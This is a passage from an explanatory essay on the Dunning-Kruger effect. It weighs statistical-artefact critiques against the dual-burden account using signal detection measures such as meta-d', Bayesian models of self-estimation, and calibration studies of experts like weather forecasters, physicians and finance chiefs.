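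Krueger and Mueller also used two tests, one to measure skill and the other to calculate overestimation, but they may have underestimated how strongly the two are related. Scores on the second test also depended partly on luck, which weakens any relation with them. Feld and colleagues report that scores on the two tests correlated at 0.56 in the easy version and only 0.17 in the hard one. With tests that unreliable, a real relation between skill and overestimation could easily disappear.

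Overestimation fell by 0.60 for each extra point of skill, which means that students' predictions rose by 0.40. Low-skilled students really were more overconfident than high-skilled ones, which is good evidence that the pattern is more than an artefact of luck. But Feld and colleagues fitted a single straight line to everyone. The result is what we would expect if b were 0.40 for strong and weak students alike, so we can't tell from it whether the weak ones had less insight.

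Magnus and Peresetsky complain that people confuse slope with correlation, and their data also show the difference. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the predictions and divided by the spread of the grades. Before the correction, predictions rose by only 0.23 per grade point, although predictions and grades correlated at about 0.54, because the predictions had less than half the spread of the grades. The students had a reasonable idea of who would do better, but they were reluctant to predict very bad or very good grades.

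### The ends of the scale

A student who usually scores 98 out of 100 has far more room to predict too low than too high. Magnus and Peresetsky argue that this is enough to explain the whole pattern. The 665 Moscow students had predicted their grades halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. To remove any general optimism or pessimism, Magnus and Peresetsky first adjusted the predictions so that their average each year matched the average grade. They then modeled each prediction as the student's actual grade plus random error, with the prediction kept between 0 and 100.

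Magnus and Peresetsky report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact, but the fit depends on how much random error their model allows. The errors in the students' predictions of their grades had a standard deviation of about 13 points. With a value of 12.7, the model matched the average predictions of students with low grades but not those of students with high grades. To match the averages closely across all grades, they had to raise the standard deviation to about 30 points, more than double the observed figure.

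The ends of the scale matter for people who score near them, as Kruger and Dunning accepted, but they are less persuasive as a complete explanation. A student with a grade of 30 whose predictions are typically off by 13 points will very rarely predict a grade near zero.

### Random numbers and "autocorrelation"

Researchers have also produced the Dunning-Kruger graph from random numbers. Magnus and Peresetsky describe a simulation by Ackerman and colleagues in which people's knowledge and self-reported knowledge had a correlation of just 0.19. Nuhfer and colleagues did something similar. A popular essay, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, goes much further. It states that the effect appears even in random data constructed not to contain it, and concludes that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology.

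"Autocorrelation" here means correlating something with itself. A person's error is her self-estimate minus her score. Comparing errors with scores puts the score on both sides, so a negative relation seems guaranteed.

Suppose we give everyone in a large group a random percentile for their test score and an unrelated random percentile for their self-estimate. The bottom quarter will average about 12.5 on the test, but their self-estimates will average 50, so they will overestimate themselves by 37.5 points on average. The top quarter will underestimate themselves by the same amount.

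If people's self-estimates are unrelated to their scores, as in this imaginary group, they have no self-knowledge. Someone at the 5th percentile is as likely to claim the 95th as the 5th. The low scorers really do overestimate themselves, so it is a mistake to think that the group was made without the effect. In the formula, m is 50 and b is 0.

A group would need some self-knowledge to avoid the pattern. If everyone knew their rank exactly, every error would be zero, so subtracting the score from each self-estimate and comparing the result with the score doesn't by itself produce the pattern.

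The argument does work when scores depend only on luck. If people guess the results of 20 coin tosses and all sensibly expect to get 10 right, those who get 6 right will seem to have overestimated themselves by 4. Feld and colleagues removed this artefact, and most of the pattern remained in their data. In the random-number simulations, everyone is equally ignorant of their own performance, yet the graph looks as if the low scorers have a special problem. So the graph alone cannot support the dual-burden account, although it gives no reason to think that low scorers judge themselves well.

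### Looking at the shape of the line

Since a flat line fits both accounts, Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed in 2020 to look at its shape and the scatter around it. Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*. If less able people know less about their own ability, their self-estimates should lie further from the line, above or below it. The line should also curve, flat among the less able and steeper among the more able, whose self-estimates follow their ability more closely. If everyone's self-estimates have the same noise and bias, the line should be straight and the scatter even.

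Gignac and Zajenkowski measured people's intelligence and asked them to estimate it. When they divided people into quarters by measured intelligence, the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared. But the relationship between measured and estimated intelligence was essentially a straight line, and the scatter of estimates around it did not differ reliably between less and more intelligent people. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact.

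Hiller (2023) disputes the result on scatter, arguing in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that it probably came from how Gignac and Zajenkowski recoded people's answers about their own intelligence. The test would also miss an error that all the low scorers shared. If they all placed themselves at about the 60th percentile, their estimates would scatter very little, although they would all be badly wrong.

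A straight line isn't decisive either. Imagine that everyone fails to notice half of their mistakes on a 20-question test. A student who gets 8 right makes 12 mistakes, misses 6 of them and believes she got 14. A student who gets 16 right makes 4 mistakes, misses 2 and believes he got 18. The weaker student overestimates herself by 6 and the stronger one by 2, and students at every other level fall on the same straight line. Here people overestimate themselves because they can't see their mistakes, as Kruger and Dunning claimed, but the weaker student does so more because she makes more mistakes, not because she is worse at spotting them. A curve would therefore be evidence that less skilled people are worse at spotting their mistakes, but a straight line doesn't rule out unnoticed mistakes as the cause of the overestimation.

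Hofer and colleagues applied the tests to 281 people, mostly university students, who estimated their general, verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. Dividing people into quarters indicated the effect for every type except numerical intelligence, while the newer tests gave some support for it only for verbal intelligence. But a group of students contains few people of low ability, which makes a change in the slope hard to detect.

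Research on creativity found a similar result. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked 425 people in one study and another 317 in a second to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick or a car tyre. Judges rated the ideas, and participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with other people. This made eight comparisons across the two studies.

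In all eight, the lowest quarter overestimated themselves the most, and less creative people's self-ratings lay slightly further from the line. But the correlations between creativity and distance from the line were tiny, between −0.05 and −0.13, and only four were statistically reliable. A curve in the expected direction appeared once in the first study and not at all in the second. Creativity was measured from only two or three objects per person, so the measure was not very reliable, which would have made real differences harder to find.

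These participants, unusually, rated themselves slightly below average compared with others, so their data allow a check on the formula. After the task, people in the first study placed themselves at about the 43rd percentile on average, and the published correlation and spreads give a slope of about 0.19. The formula then gives errors of about +23 for the bottom quarter and −37 for the top. The actual errors were +24 and −38, so a straight line accounts for nearly all of the error in both groups. The most creative people made the biggest errors in this pessimistic sample, as in Burson and colleagues' hard quiz.

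In the newest of these studies, *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) did find the effect. They used nationally representative data on British people followed from birth. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into one measure of ability and compared it with what the children said at 10 and 16 about their school performance and whether they were clever. Using the same kind of analysis as Gignac and Zajenkowski, they found that self-assessments followed ability more closely among the more able. Males tended to rate themselves too high relative to females, but the effect did not depend on gender.

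Luck matters much less over this study's 18 tests than over one, and its national sample includes people of low ability, whom studies of university students mostly miss. But a child's opinion of whether she is clever is not an estimate of a test score, and the finding that self-assessments follow ability less closely among less able people doesn't mean that they overestimate themselves. Still, this study is the best evidence among these that self-knowledge really is weaker among people of low ability. The difference doesn't appear in the student samples, perhaps because it is too small or too concentrated among people of low ability.

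### Dunning's exchange with McIntosh and Della Sala

McIntosh and Della Sala's article on dice and double-dipping appeared in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, and Dunning replied there in March 2022. He complained that they had called the effect a mere artefact and ignored research that answered their criticisms. The pattern had survived when Feld and colleagues avoided double-dipping and when Ehrlinger and colleagues corrected for unreliable tests. He also cited Jansen and colleagues' comparison of statistical models, which slightly favoured a model in which low scorers were worse at judging their answers.

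Dunning then cited evidence that he thought regression could not affect. Of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, but only three of them realised it. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 did. In a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism. This group knew the least and believed many myths about it.

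The first result is more open to the problem than Dunning suggests. If nearly all 95 students believed they had passed, most of the mistaken students would be ones who failed, even if both groups had equal insight. The video result is more interesting because, after watching what they had done, 19 of the 36 students who failed still didn't recognise that they had failed. This suggests that many of them did not know what good resuscitation looks like.

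McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that they had never denied the pattern, which they considered strong. But they thought statistical artefacts shaped it so heavily that it provided no real evidence for the dual-burden account. Removing double-dipping doesn't settle the question, because regression occurs between any two imperfectly related measures, even precise ones such as height and weight. They also thought the autism survey came close to measuring the same thing twice, since people who believe myths about autism will do badly on a knowledge test that includes those myths.

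The two sides disagreed partly because McIntosh and Della Sala use "Dunning–Kruger effect" for the pattern, while Dunning began his reply by using it for his explanation. He ended by arguing that the effect is real because the pattern remains "regardless of what may be producing it". Low scorers do overestimate themselves more than high scorers on average, as both sides agree, and Dunning is right that this can matter whatever the cause. In one study he cites, of more than 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower in their final obstetrics and gynaecology exam had expected a B− on average.

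McIntosh and Della Sala disagree with Dunning about how common large errors are. They cite Nuhfer and colleagues, who gave a detailed self-assessment and an equally detailed test of scientific skills to over a thousand people, from new undergraduates to professors. Most people judged themselves fairly accurately. Professors' errors fell within a narrower range than undergraduates', but extreme errors were rare and were underestimates as often as overestimates. Dunning objects that the researchers then lost much of the detail by sorting people into crude groups, such as those more or less than 20 points overconfident.

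They disagree mainly about the cause. Dunning believes that low scorers overestimate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes, while McIntosh and Della Sala believe that imprecise self-estimates and general optimism produce nearly all of the pattern. Even here, they disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that someone who confidently uses the wrong rule, such as one for compound interest, may be overconfident for the reason Dunning gives. They also expect that the poorest performers will often be the worst at telling their successes from their failures, but say that this would not make those performers overconfident.

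## Knowing less versus monitoring worse

On McIntosh and Della Sala's view, people can be bad at telling their successes from their failures without being overconfident. This is possible because someone who can't tell which of her answers are right may be unsure about all of them. Psychologists can use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, to measure how much a person knows separately from how well she monitors what she knows.

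### Two ideal observers

Suppose Dana and Emil watch clouds of dots and say whether each cloud is drifting left or right. Half the clouds drift each way. In signal detection theory, the observer gets some evidence, x, on every trial. A positive x favours "right", a negative x favours "left", and evidence further from zero is stronger. The evidence is noisy, so a cloud drifting right sometimes produces a negative x. Over many trials, the values of x for rightward clouds form a bell curve centred above zero, and those for leftward clouds form a matching curve centred below it. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

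Nobody can observe x directly, but a researcher can calculate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the observer says "right" when the dots drift right, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says "right" when they drift left. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 31% becomes −0.5. Dana says "right" on 69% of rightward trials and 31% of leftward ones, so her d′ is 1. Emil's figures are 93% and 7%, so his d′ is 3.

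Now suppose that both are ideal observers, who make full use of their evidence and know how reliable it is. Their confidence in each answer is then:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′ × |x|))

Here |x| is the distance of the evidence from zero. At zero, confidence is 50%, which is a pure guess. Dana is at least 90% sure only when her evidence is 2.2 standard deviations or more from zero, which happens on about 5% of trials. Emil's evidence needs to be only 0.73 standard deviations or more from zero, which happens on about 79% of trials.

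Dana and Emil are both perfectly calibrated, since each is right 90% of the time when 90% sure. But Dana's confidence is much less informative about which of her answers are right, with an AUROC of 0.66 against Emil's 0.90. She monitors herself as well as her evidence allows, and she is less confident than Emil by the right amount, given that she knows less. Her AUROC is lower because more of her answers are close to guesses, and no amount of self-monitoring can show which guesses will turn out right.

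This is a problem for Kruger and Dunning's argument that people who always pick the most reasonable-looking option, and cannot see their mistakes, will assume they did fine. Dana always picks the likelier option and never sees a mistake, because if her evidence had favoured the other answer, she would have given it. Yet if she added up her confidence in each answer on a test of 20 such questions, she would expect to get about 14 right, and her actual score would be about the same.

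Dana would become overconfident if she overestimated the quality of her evidence. The last column of the table shows what happens if she believes her d′ is 3, like Emil's.

| | Dana (d′ = 1) | Emil (d′ = 3) | Dana, if she believes her d′ is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69% | 93% | 69% |
| Mean confidence | 69% | 93% | 85% |
| Trials on which confidence is at least 90% | 5% | 79% | 52% |
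| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

She is now overconfident by 16 points, but her AUROC is the same because she still ranks her answers in the same order. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) simulated observers with mistaken beliefs of this kind and found that even subtle errors could produce systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. So low skill inflates confidence only if people with low skill also overestimate how good their evidence is.

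### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

*The future of metacognition research* notes that AUROC changes with a person's performance on the task, so it can't separate knowing less from monitoring worse. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d′ to deal with this. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need for their confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's ratings do. It measures the person's metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d′.

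Metacognitive efficiency, also called the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′. It is 1 for an ideal observer, so Dana and Emil both score 1, although her meta-d′ is 1 and his is 3. Farid answers as accurately as Emil, but his ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, so his efficiency is 0.5. His confidence is more informative than Dana's because he knows much more, but he monitors himself worse than she does.

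Researchers also measure metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency towards high or low confidence. They calculate the person's average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers, then weight the two averages equally so that a high score on the task does not by itself raise the measured bias.

### Shared information or a shared process

Kruger and Dunning's claim that judging takes the same skills as doing could mean that both use the same information. Dana's weak evidence, for example, limits both how well she answers and how well she can judge her answers. The claim could also mean that both use the same mental process, so that people who are bad at working out answers are also bad at using what they know to judge them. McIntosh and colleagues point out that these readings lead to different predictions. If the two tasks share only information, meta-d′ should rise with d′ while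 efficiency stays level. If they also share a process, efficiency should rise with skill too.

Kruger and Dunning's grammar example fits the shared-information reading, because a person uses the same knowledge of a rule to write a sentence and to check it. But their use of the term "metacognitive skill" suggests something more like a shared process.

Fleming and Daw's models show that an answer and the confidence in it can share information to different degrees. In the simplest model, which they call first-order, the observer bases both on the same evidence, x. With two options, her confidence can never fall below 50%, so she can never think that she has made a mistake. But people often notice a mistake almost immediately. One explanation is that more evidence arrives after they answer.

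Fleming and Daw propose a more general, second-order model, in which a person has separate but related evidence for acting and for judging. She estimates how likely her answer is to be right from the evidence for judging and from the answer she gave, much as she would judge someone else's answer. The model also explains why people in Siedlecka and colleagues' anagram experiment judged themselves more accurately after deciding, since their decision gave them another clue.

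In the simulations, the more closely the two kinds of evidence agreed, the fewer errors the observer detected, even though she performed just as well. This is a precise version of the dual burden, because someone who checks her work with exactly the evidence that misled her won't find the mistake. But this problem applies to experts as much as to beginners. When the evidence for judging is good and partly independent, people can judge their answers better than their performance would suggest, which gives an efficiency above 1. Maniscalco and Lau suspected such values were artefacts of measurement, but Fleming and Daw say they routinely occur in experiments.

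### A Bayesian model of 7,000 test-takers

Jansen and colleagues tested whether low scorers are worse at judging their answers by modelling how a rational person would estimate her own score. She begins with beliefs about her ability and the difficulty of the test. As she works through the questions, she forms an impression of whether she got each one right, and this impression is wrong with probability ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 she always knows whether she was right, and at ε = 0.5 she might as well toss a coin. If p is her chance of answering correctly, given her ability and the difficulty of the question, then:

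chance of thinking she was right = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

The first part covers right answers she recognises as right, and the second covers wrong answers she mistakes for right. For multiple-choice tests, the model also allows for lucky guesses. She then combines her impressions with her initial beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

As in Moore and Healy's rule, low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves even when ε is zero, because people give weight to their starting belief. A larger ε makes estimates depend less on actual scores, which flattens the line.

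Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model. In one, ε is the same for everyone. In the other, which represents Kruger and Dunning's account, it falls as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

If α is above zero, low scorers misjudge their answers more often, and the line is flatter at the bottom than at the top. Gignac and Zajenkowski had looked for the same kind of curve.

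Jansen and colleagues repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies to see which version fitted better. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used questions as close to the originals as Kruger and Dunning could supply.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
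| Best-fitting ε if it is the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Best-fitting ε if it varies, for scores from 0 to 20 | 0.45 down to 0.35 | 0.50 down to 0.35 |
| Reduction in squared error from letting ε vary | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The version with a varying ε fitted reliably better in both studies. With samples this large, the curve is almost certainly real, but it is slight. On the grammar test, ε would be 0.42 for someone with 6 right answers and 0.38 for someone with 14. Based on the published figures, the model with a constant ε explains about 8% of the variation in people's estimates of their grammar scores, and the one with a varying ε explains about 9%. For logic, they explain about 4% and 5.5%. Most of the variation is among people with the same score, and neither version explains it.

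This may also be why smaller studies found mostly straight lines. When Jansen and colleagues planned their research, they simulated samples from pilot data, and even with 4,000 people per sample, the version with a varying ε performed better only 82% to 85% of the time. A study of a few hundred students could easily miss a curve this slight.

Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores rather than from judgments of single answers, so we shouldn't take its value literally. An ε of 0.35 for someone with a perfect score would mean that she misjudges about a third of her answers, which is hard to believe. The researchers also found that changing how firmly people hold their starting beliefs has a similar effect to changing ε. It is safer to read ε as a measure of how little people's estimates respond to their actual scores.

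### Confidence in single answers

McIntosh and colleagues did collect confidence in individual answers. Their study was a Registered Report, so the journal approved the methods and planned analyses before data collection. The 151 participants, all university students or graduates, solved puzzles, each showing a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. They chose the missing shape from two options, so the researchers could calculate d′.

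Participants first solved 48 baseline puzzles, which measured their skill. They then solved 90 test puzzles, rating their confidence after each one from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Finally, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on the test puzzles. Using separate puzzles to measure skill avoided using the same answers to measure both skill and the accuracy of self-assessment. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75.

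Participants with lower baseline skill tended to overestimate themselves more, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. On average, participants overestimated their rank, placing themselves at the 58th percentile, but underestimated their score, putting it at 62 when it was 78, on a scale where 0 was chance performance and 100 was perfect. The lopsidedness therefore reversed for scores, with the best performers making the larger errors, as the noise-plus-bias account predicts.

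The table shows how the three measures of metacognition varied with d′ on the test puzzles.

| | Correlation with d′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-d′) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ ÷ d′) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but by about as much as we would expect given that they knew less. There was no sign that they made poorer use of what they knew. These results support the shared-information reading of Kruger and Dunning's claim and count against the shared-process reading.

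Poor performers were also less confident than good ones. Participants at every level gave low confidence ratings when they were wrong, below 2.5 on average. The best performers were much more confident when they were right, but the poorest performers, even when right, were barely more confident than the best performers were when wrong.

The data from McIntosh and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that the poor performers were not overconfident. The poorest performers did little better than guessing, yet their average rating was 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave about the same rating when they were wrong. But an ideal observer as skilled as Emil would be 74% sure, on average, when wrong, because his errors happen when the evidence is misleading. Someone who is nearly guessing should be little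 more than 50% sure. Because the scale did not use percentages, we can't tell whether a rating of 2.3 was too high. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the lowest rating because it seems to mean they are sure they were wrong.

### What drives the pattern

McIntosh and colleagues also used path analysis, a statistical method for dividing a correlation among the routes that could produce it. Skill might affect overestimation through performance on the test puzzles, or through metacognitive sensitivity, efficiency or bias. For overestimation of rank, the total effect of skill was −0.54. The route through performance contributed −0.69 and the three metacognitive routes together contributed +0.15, so differences in metacognition slightly weakened the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate their rank more.

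The result for raw scores is less clear. In the full model, performance contributed −0.17 and metacognition −0.12, both in the direction the dual-burden account predicts, but neither figure was reliably different from zero. After the researchers dropped the weakest routes, as planned, performance contributed −0.45 and metacognition +0.15.

McIntosh and colleagues also tried a model with performance as the only route, and it beat the others by a very large margin on AIC, a common measure of how well a model fits for its complexity. The improvement probably isn't decisive, as they call it, because AIC can only compare models of the same data, and removing the metacognitive measures leaves a model with less data to explain.

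Performance was also almost certain to dominate this analysis. Overestimation is a person's estimate minus her performance, so when estimates follow performance only loosely, most of the variation in overestimation comes from performance. Here the correlations between estimates and performance were 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. McIntosh and colleagues make the same point and consider it the real explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't explain why estimates follow performance so loosely. If everyone missed half of their mistakes, as in the earlier example of the 20-question test, differences in performance would account for the whole pattern, yet unnoticed mistakes would still be the cause. The study is good evidence that the pattern does not come from unskilled people monitoring themselves worse than skilled people do, but it doesn't rule out a failure of monitoring that everyone shares.

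Members of the same team had found something similar in 2019 with tasks that require little knowledge: pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been. People less skilled at these tasks also had less insight into how well they had done, but their lack of insight contributed little to the pattern.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Dunning cites Jansen and colleagues' result as support for the 1999 account, while McIntosh and colleagues say that their own result refutes it. But ε, unlike efficiency, does not correct for how much a person knows. Suppose Dana and Emil must mark each of their answers as right or wrong. Both will mark all of them right, because each answer was more likely right than wrong. Dana will mismark 31% of her answers and Emil 7% of his, although both monitor themselves perfectly. So if low scorers know less but monitor themselves equally well, we should still expect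 them to have a higher ε.

Both studies found that less skilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues' result fits either reading of Kruger and Dunning's claim. Only McIntosh and colleagues measured something that could distinguish between the two readings.

They seem to disagree more about whether this difference adds to the pattern. In Jansen and colleagues' model, it makes low scorers overestimate themselves slightly more. In McIntosh and colleagues' analysis of rank, differences in metacognition had a slight effect in the opposite direction. But Jansen and colleagues studied only estimates of raw scores, for which McIntosh and colleagues' results were ambiguous. McIntosh and colleagues also accept that the factor Jansen's team identified might explain a minor part of the pattern, and neither study suggests that it explains much.

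### Later tests and the limits of the M-ratio

Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, tested the relation between skill and efficiency in 500 Americans, who judged whether 140 news headlines were true and rated their confidence in each judgement. Their average efficiency was 0.86. Democrats were more accurate than Republicans, but their efficiency was no higher.

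At first, the least accurate quarter seemed to have the highest efficiency. But d′ is the denominator of the ratio, so bad luck on the headlines could both put someone in the bottom quarter and raise their measured efficiency. This is double-dipping again, but here it makes the low scorers look better. When Dobbs and colleagues measured accuracy on the odd-numbered headlines and efficiency on the even-numbered ones, or the reverse, efficiency did not differ reliably between the quarters.

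Dobbs and colleagues contrast this with a study by Lyons and colleagues, in which people judged headlines and then compared their own ability to spot false news with that of other Americans. Three in four overestimated themselves, and the worst performers overestimated themselves most. People may therefore have a fair sense of which answers to doubt and still misjudge how they compare with others. However, the headline task was fairly easy, since about 80% of judgements were correct. A harder task might have given a different result.

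The M-ratio is an imperfect measure. *Measuring metacognitive performance* analyses data from nearly 7,000 people and finds that the ratio falls slightly as d′ rises, by about 0.08 for each unit, even when the two are measured on separate trials. In simulations, random noise in confidence ratings produced a similar decline. The decline could explain a slightly negative correlation like the one McIntosh and colleagues found, and could also hide a small advantage for skilled people.

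The ratio is also unstable. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that the same people's ratios on different days correlated at only 0.23 when calculated from 100 trials, and at 0.42 when calculated from 400. McIntosh and colleagues had 90 trials per person. With a measure this noisy, a true correlation between skill and efficiency might appear at less than half its real size. But the top of their confidence interval was only 0.05, and even double that would be a weak correlation.

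Despite these faults, the correction removes most of the effect of task difficulty. In the same assessment, easier versions of a task raised meta-d′ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average compared with harder versions, but lowered the ratio by only about 0.2.

Meta-d′ also requires a task with two options, which excludes essays, debates and most exams. The same problem arises with language models. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using meta-d′ whenever possible, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) shows that on free-form questions the ratio is near 1 by construction.

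### Confident misconceptions

Like McIntosh and Della Sala, McIntosh and colleagues make an exception for people who confidently follow a wrong rule. In signal detection terms, such a person's x is far from zero on the wrong side, so she will be at least as confident as someone who knows the right rule.

The Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick problems, works this way. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

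*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports four studies in which German, American and Portuguese participants were as confident in their wrong answers to such problems as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. They still had some insight, since people who solved the problems were more confident than those who didn't. Overconfidence was greatest when a problem had a tempting wrong answer, which suggests that the temptation, and not just the difficulty, causes it. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a study of intuitive errors on the same test, suggests that one reason is speed, since intuitive wrong answers come to mind quickly and people tend to feel surer of answers they reach quickly.

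McIntosh and colleagues regard misconceptions as special cases, but how common they are depends on the subject. The grid puzzles use abstract shapes, about which few people hold mistaken theories. Only two of the 155 eligible participants did no better than chance on the baseline puzzles, so few can have been following a wrong rule consistently. The puzzles were therefore an unfavourable test of the dual-burden account, while Kruger and Dunning's card problems were a favourable one. Grammar probably falls between the two, since some students don't know a rule and others, like the writer of "between you and I", have learned a wrong one.

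Findings from recent studies in other subjects conflict on how confident low scorers are. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect: How Single Mistakes Go Undetected By Low Performers*, gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge each of their answers. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers, which Coutinho and colleagues take as support for the dual-burden account. Their failure to tell right answers from wrong ones is weak evidence for that account, because people who know less will do this worse however well they monitor themselves. Their high confidence is better evidence, because a lack of information alone should have made them unsure.

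*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports the opposite. People who did badly on a knowledge test had relatively low confidence in all their answers, including the right ones. This is surprising if misconceptions are the main source of overconfidence, because myths about Covid and vaccines are common. But a low average could hide a few false beliefs that people hold firmly. Researchers could check this by comparing people's confidence in popular wrong answers with their confidence in rare ones. If misconceptions are responsible, low scorers should be overconfident mainly when they choose a popular wrong answer, and unsure when they choose a rare one.

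## What expertise and feedback do for people's self-assessment

In the signal detection model, an observer with good evidence is well calibrated only if she also knows how good that evidence is. Professional training improves a person's evidence, but it may not teach her how far to trust it. People in some professions seem to learn this far better than people in others.

### Weather forecasters, doctors, finance chiefs and political experts

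Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from everyday forecasting and experiments in the United States that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities of rain.

They could do the same for temperatures. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler had four experienced forecasters give ranges for the high or low temperature and the probability that each range would be correct. Their 50% ranges contained the true temperature about half the time, and their 75% ranges about three quarters of the time.

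In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), physicians at an outpatient clinic greatly overestimated the chance that their patients had pneumonia. When they put the chance at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had it. Although their estimates were badly calibrated, the physicians knew which symptoms were more informative and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was. They may have overestimated partly out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

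Caution is a weaker explanation for the results of a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, in which 118 physicians diagnosed four written cases. They got 55% of the easier cases right and 6% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. These physicians showed the hard–easy effect despite their years of training.

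In *Managerial Miscalibration*, also from 2013, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market's return from company finance chiefs over ten years. Each finance chief gave a low figure and a high figure that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Anyone can work out a sound range from past returns, even though nobody can predict the next year's return with much precision. Annual returns have typically had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percentage points, so an 80% range should be roughly 40 to 50 points wide.

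The longest of these studies is described in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over two decades, Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain did not happen. Specialists forecast events in their own field little better than experts from other fields did. *Waste Reduction Strategies*, a review of talent selection in sport, adds that in some fields the best-known predictors have often done worse than less well-known ones.

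### Why experts' ranges miss as often as novices'

None of these studies shows whether experts are better calibrated than novices on the same questions. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) made that comparison in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, with 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone answered 20 questions about the technology industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert in one half and novice in the other. This design keeps differences in age or general caution from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

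For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. McKenzie and colleagues told them to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but the participants missed about 24.

Some questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of the university's students who were graduates. On these, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, which was not a reliable difference. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which made their ranges more likely to contain it, but their ranges were also narrower, which almost cancelled out that advantage.

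A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a novice's best guesses have errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and an expert's have errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range must extend 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the guess:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors | 20 points | 10 points |
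| Range needed to be right 90% of the time | guess ± 33 | guess ± 16 |
| Range given | guess ± 11 | guess ± 5.5 |
| How often the range given contains the truth | 42% | 42% |

The expert in this example knows that she has better evidence than the novice, and she narrows her range by the right proportion. But both of them make their ranges about a third as wide as they should be, because they overestimate the quality of their evidence by the same factor.

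On questions that asked for a quantity, 43% of experts' ranges contained the true answer, compared with 36% of novices' ranges. Most of the difference came from students answering questions about the technology industry, where the true answers averaged over 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers.

They also review earlier studies of professionals, whose results appear here with those of the finance chiefs and weather forecasters.

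| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on their own field, percentage questions | 90% | 44% |
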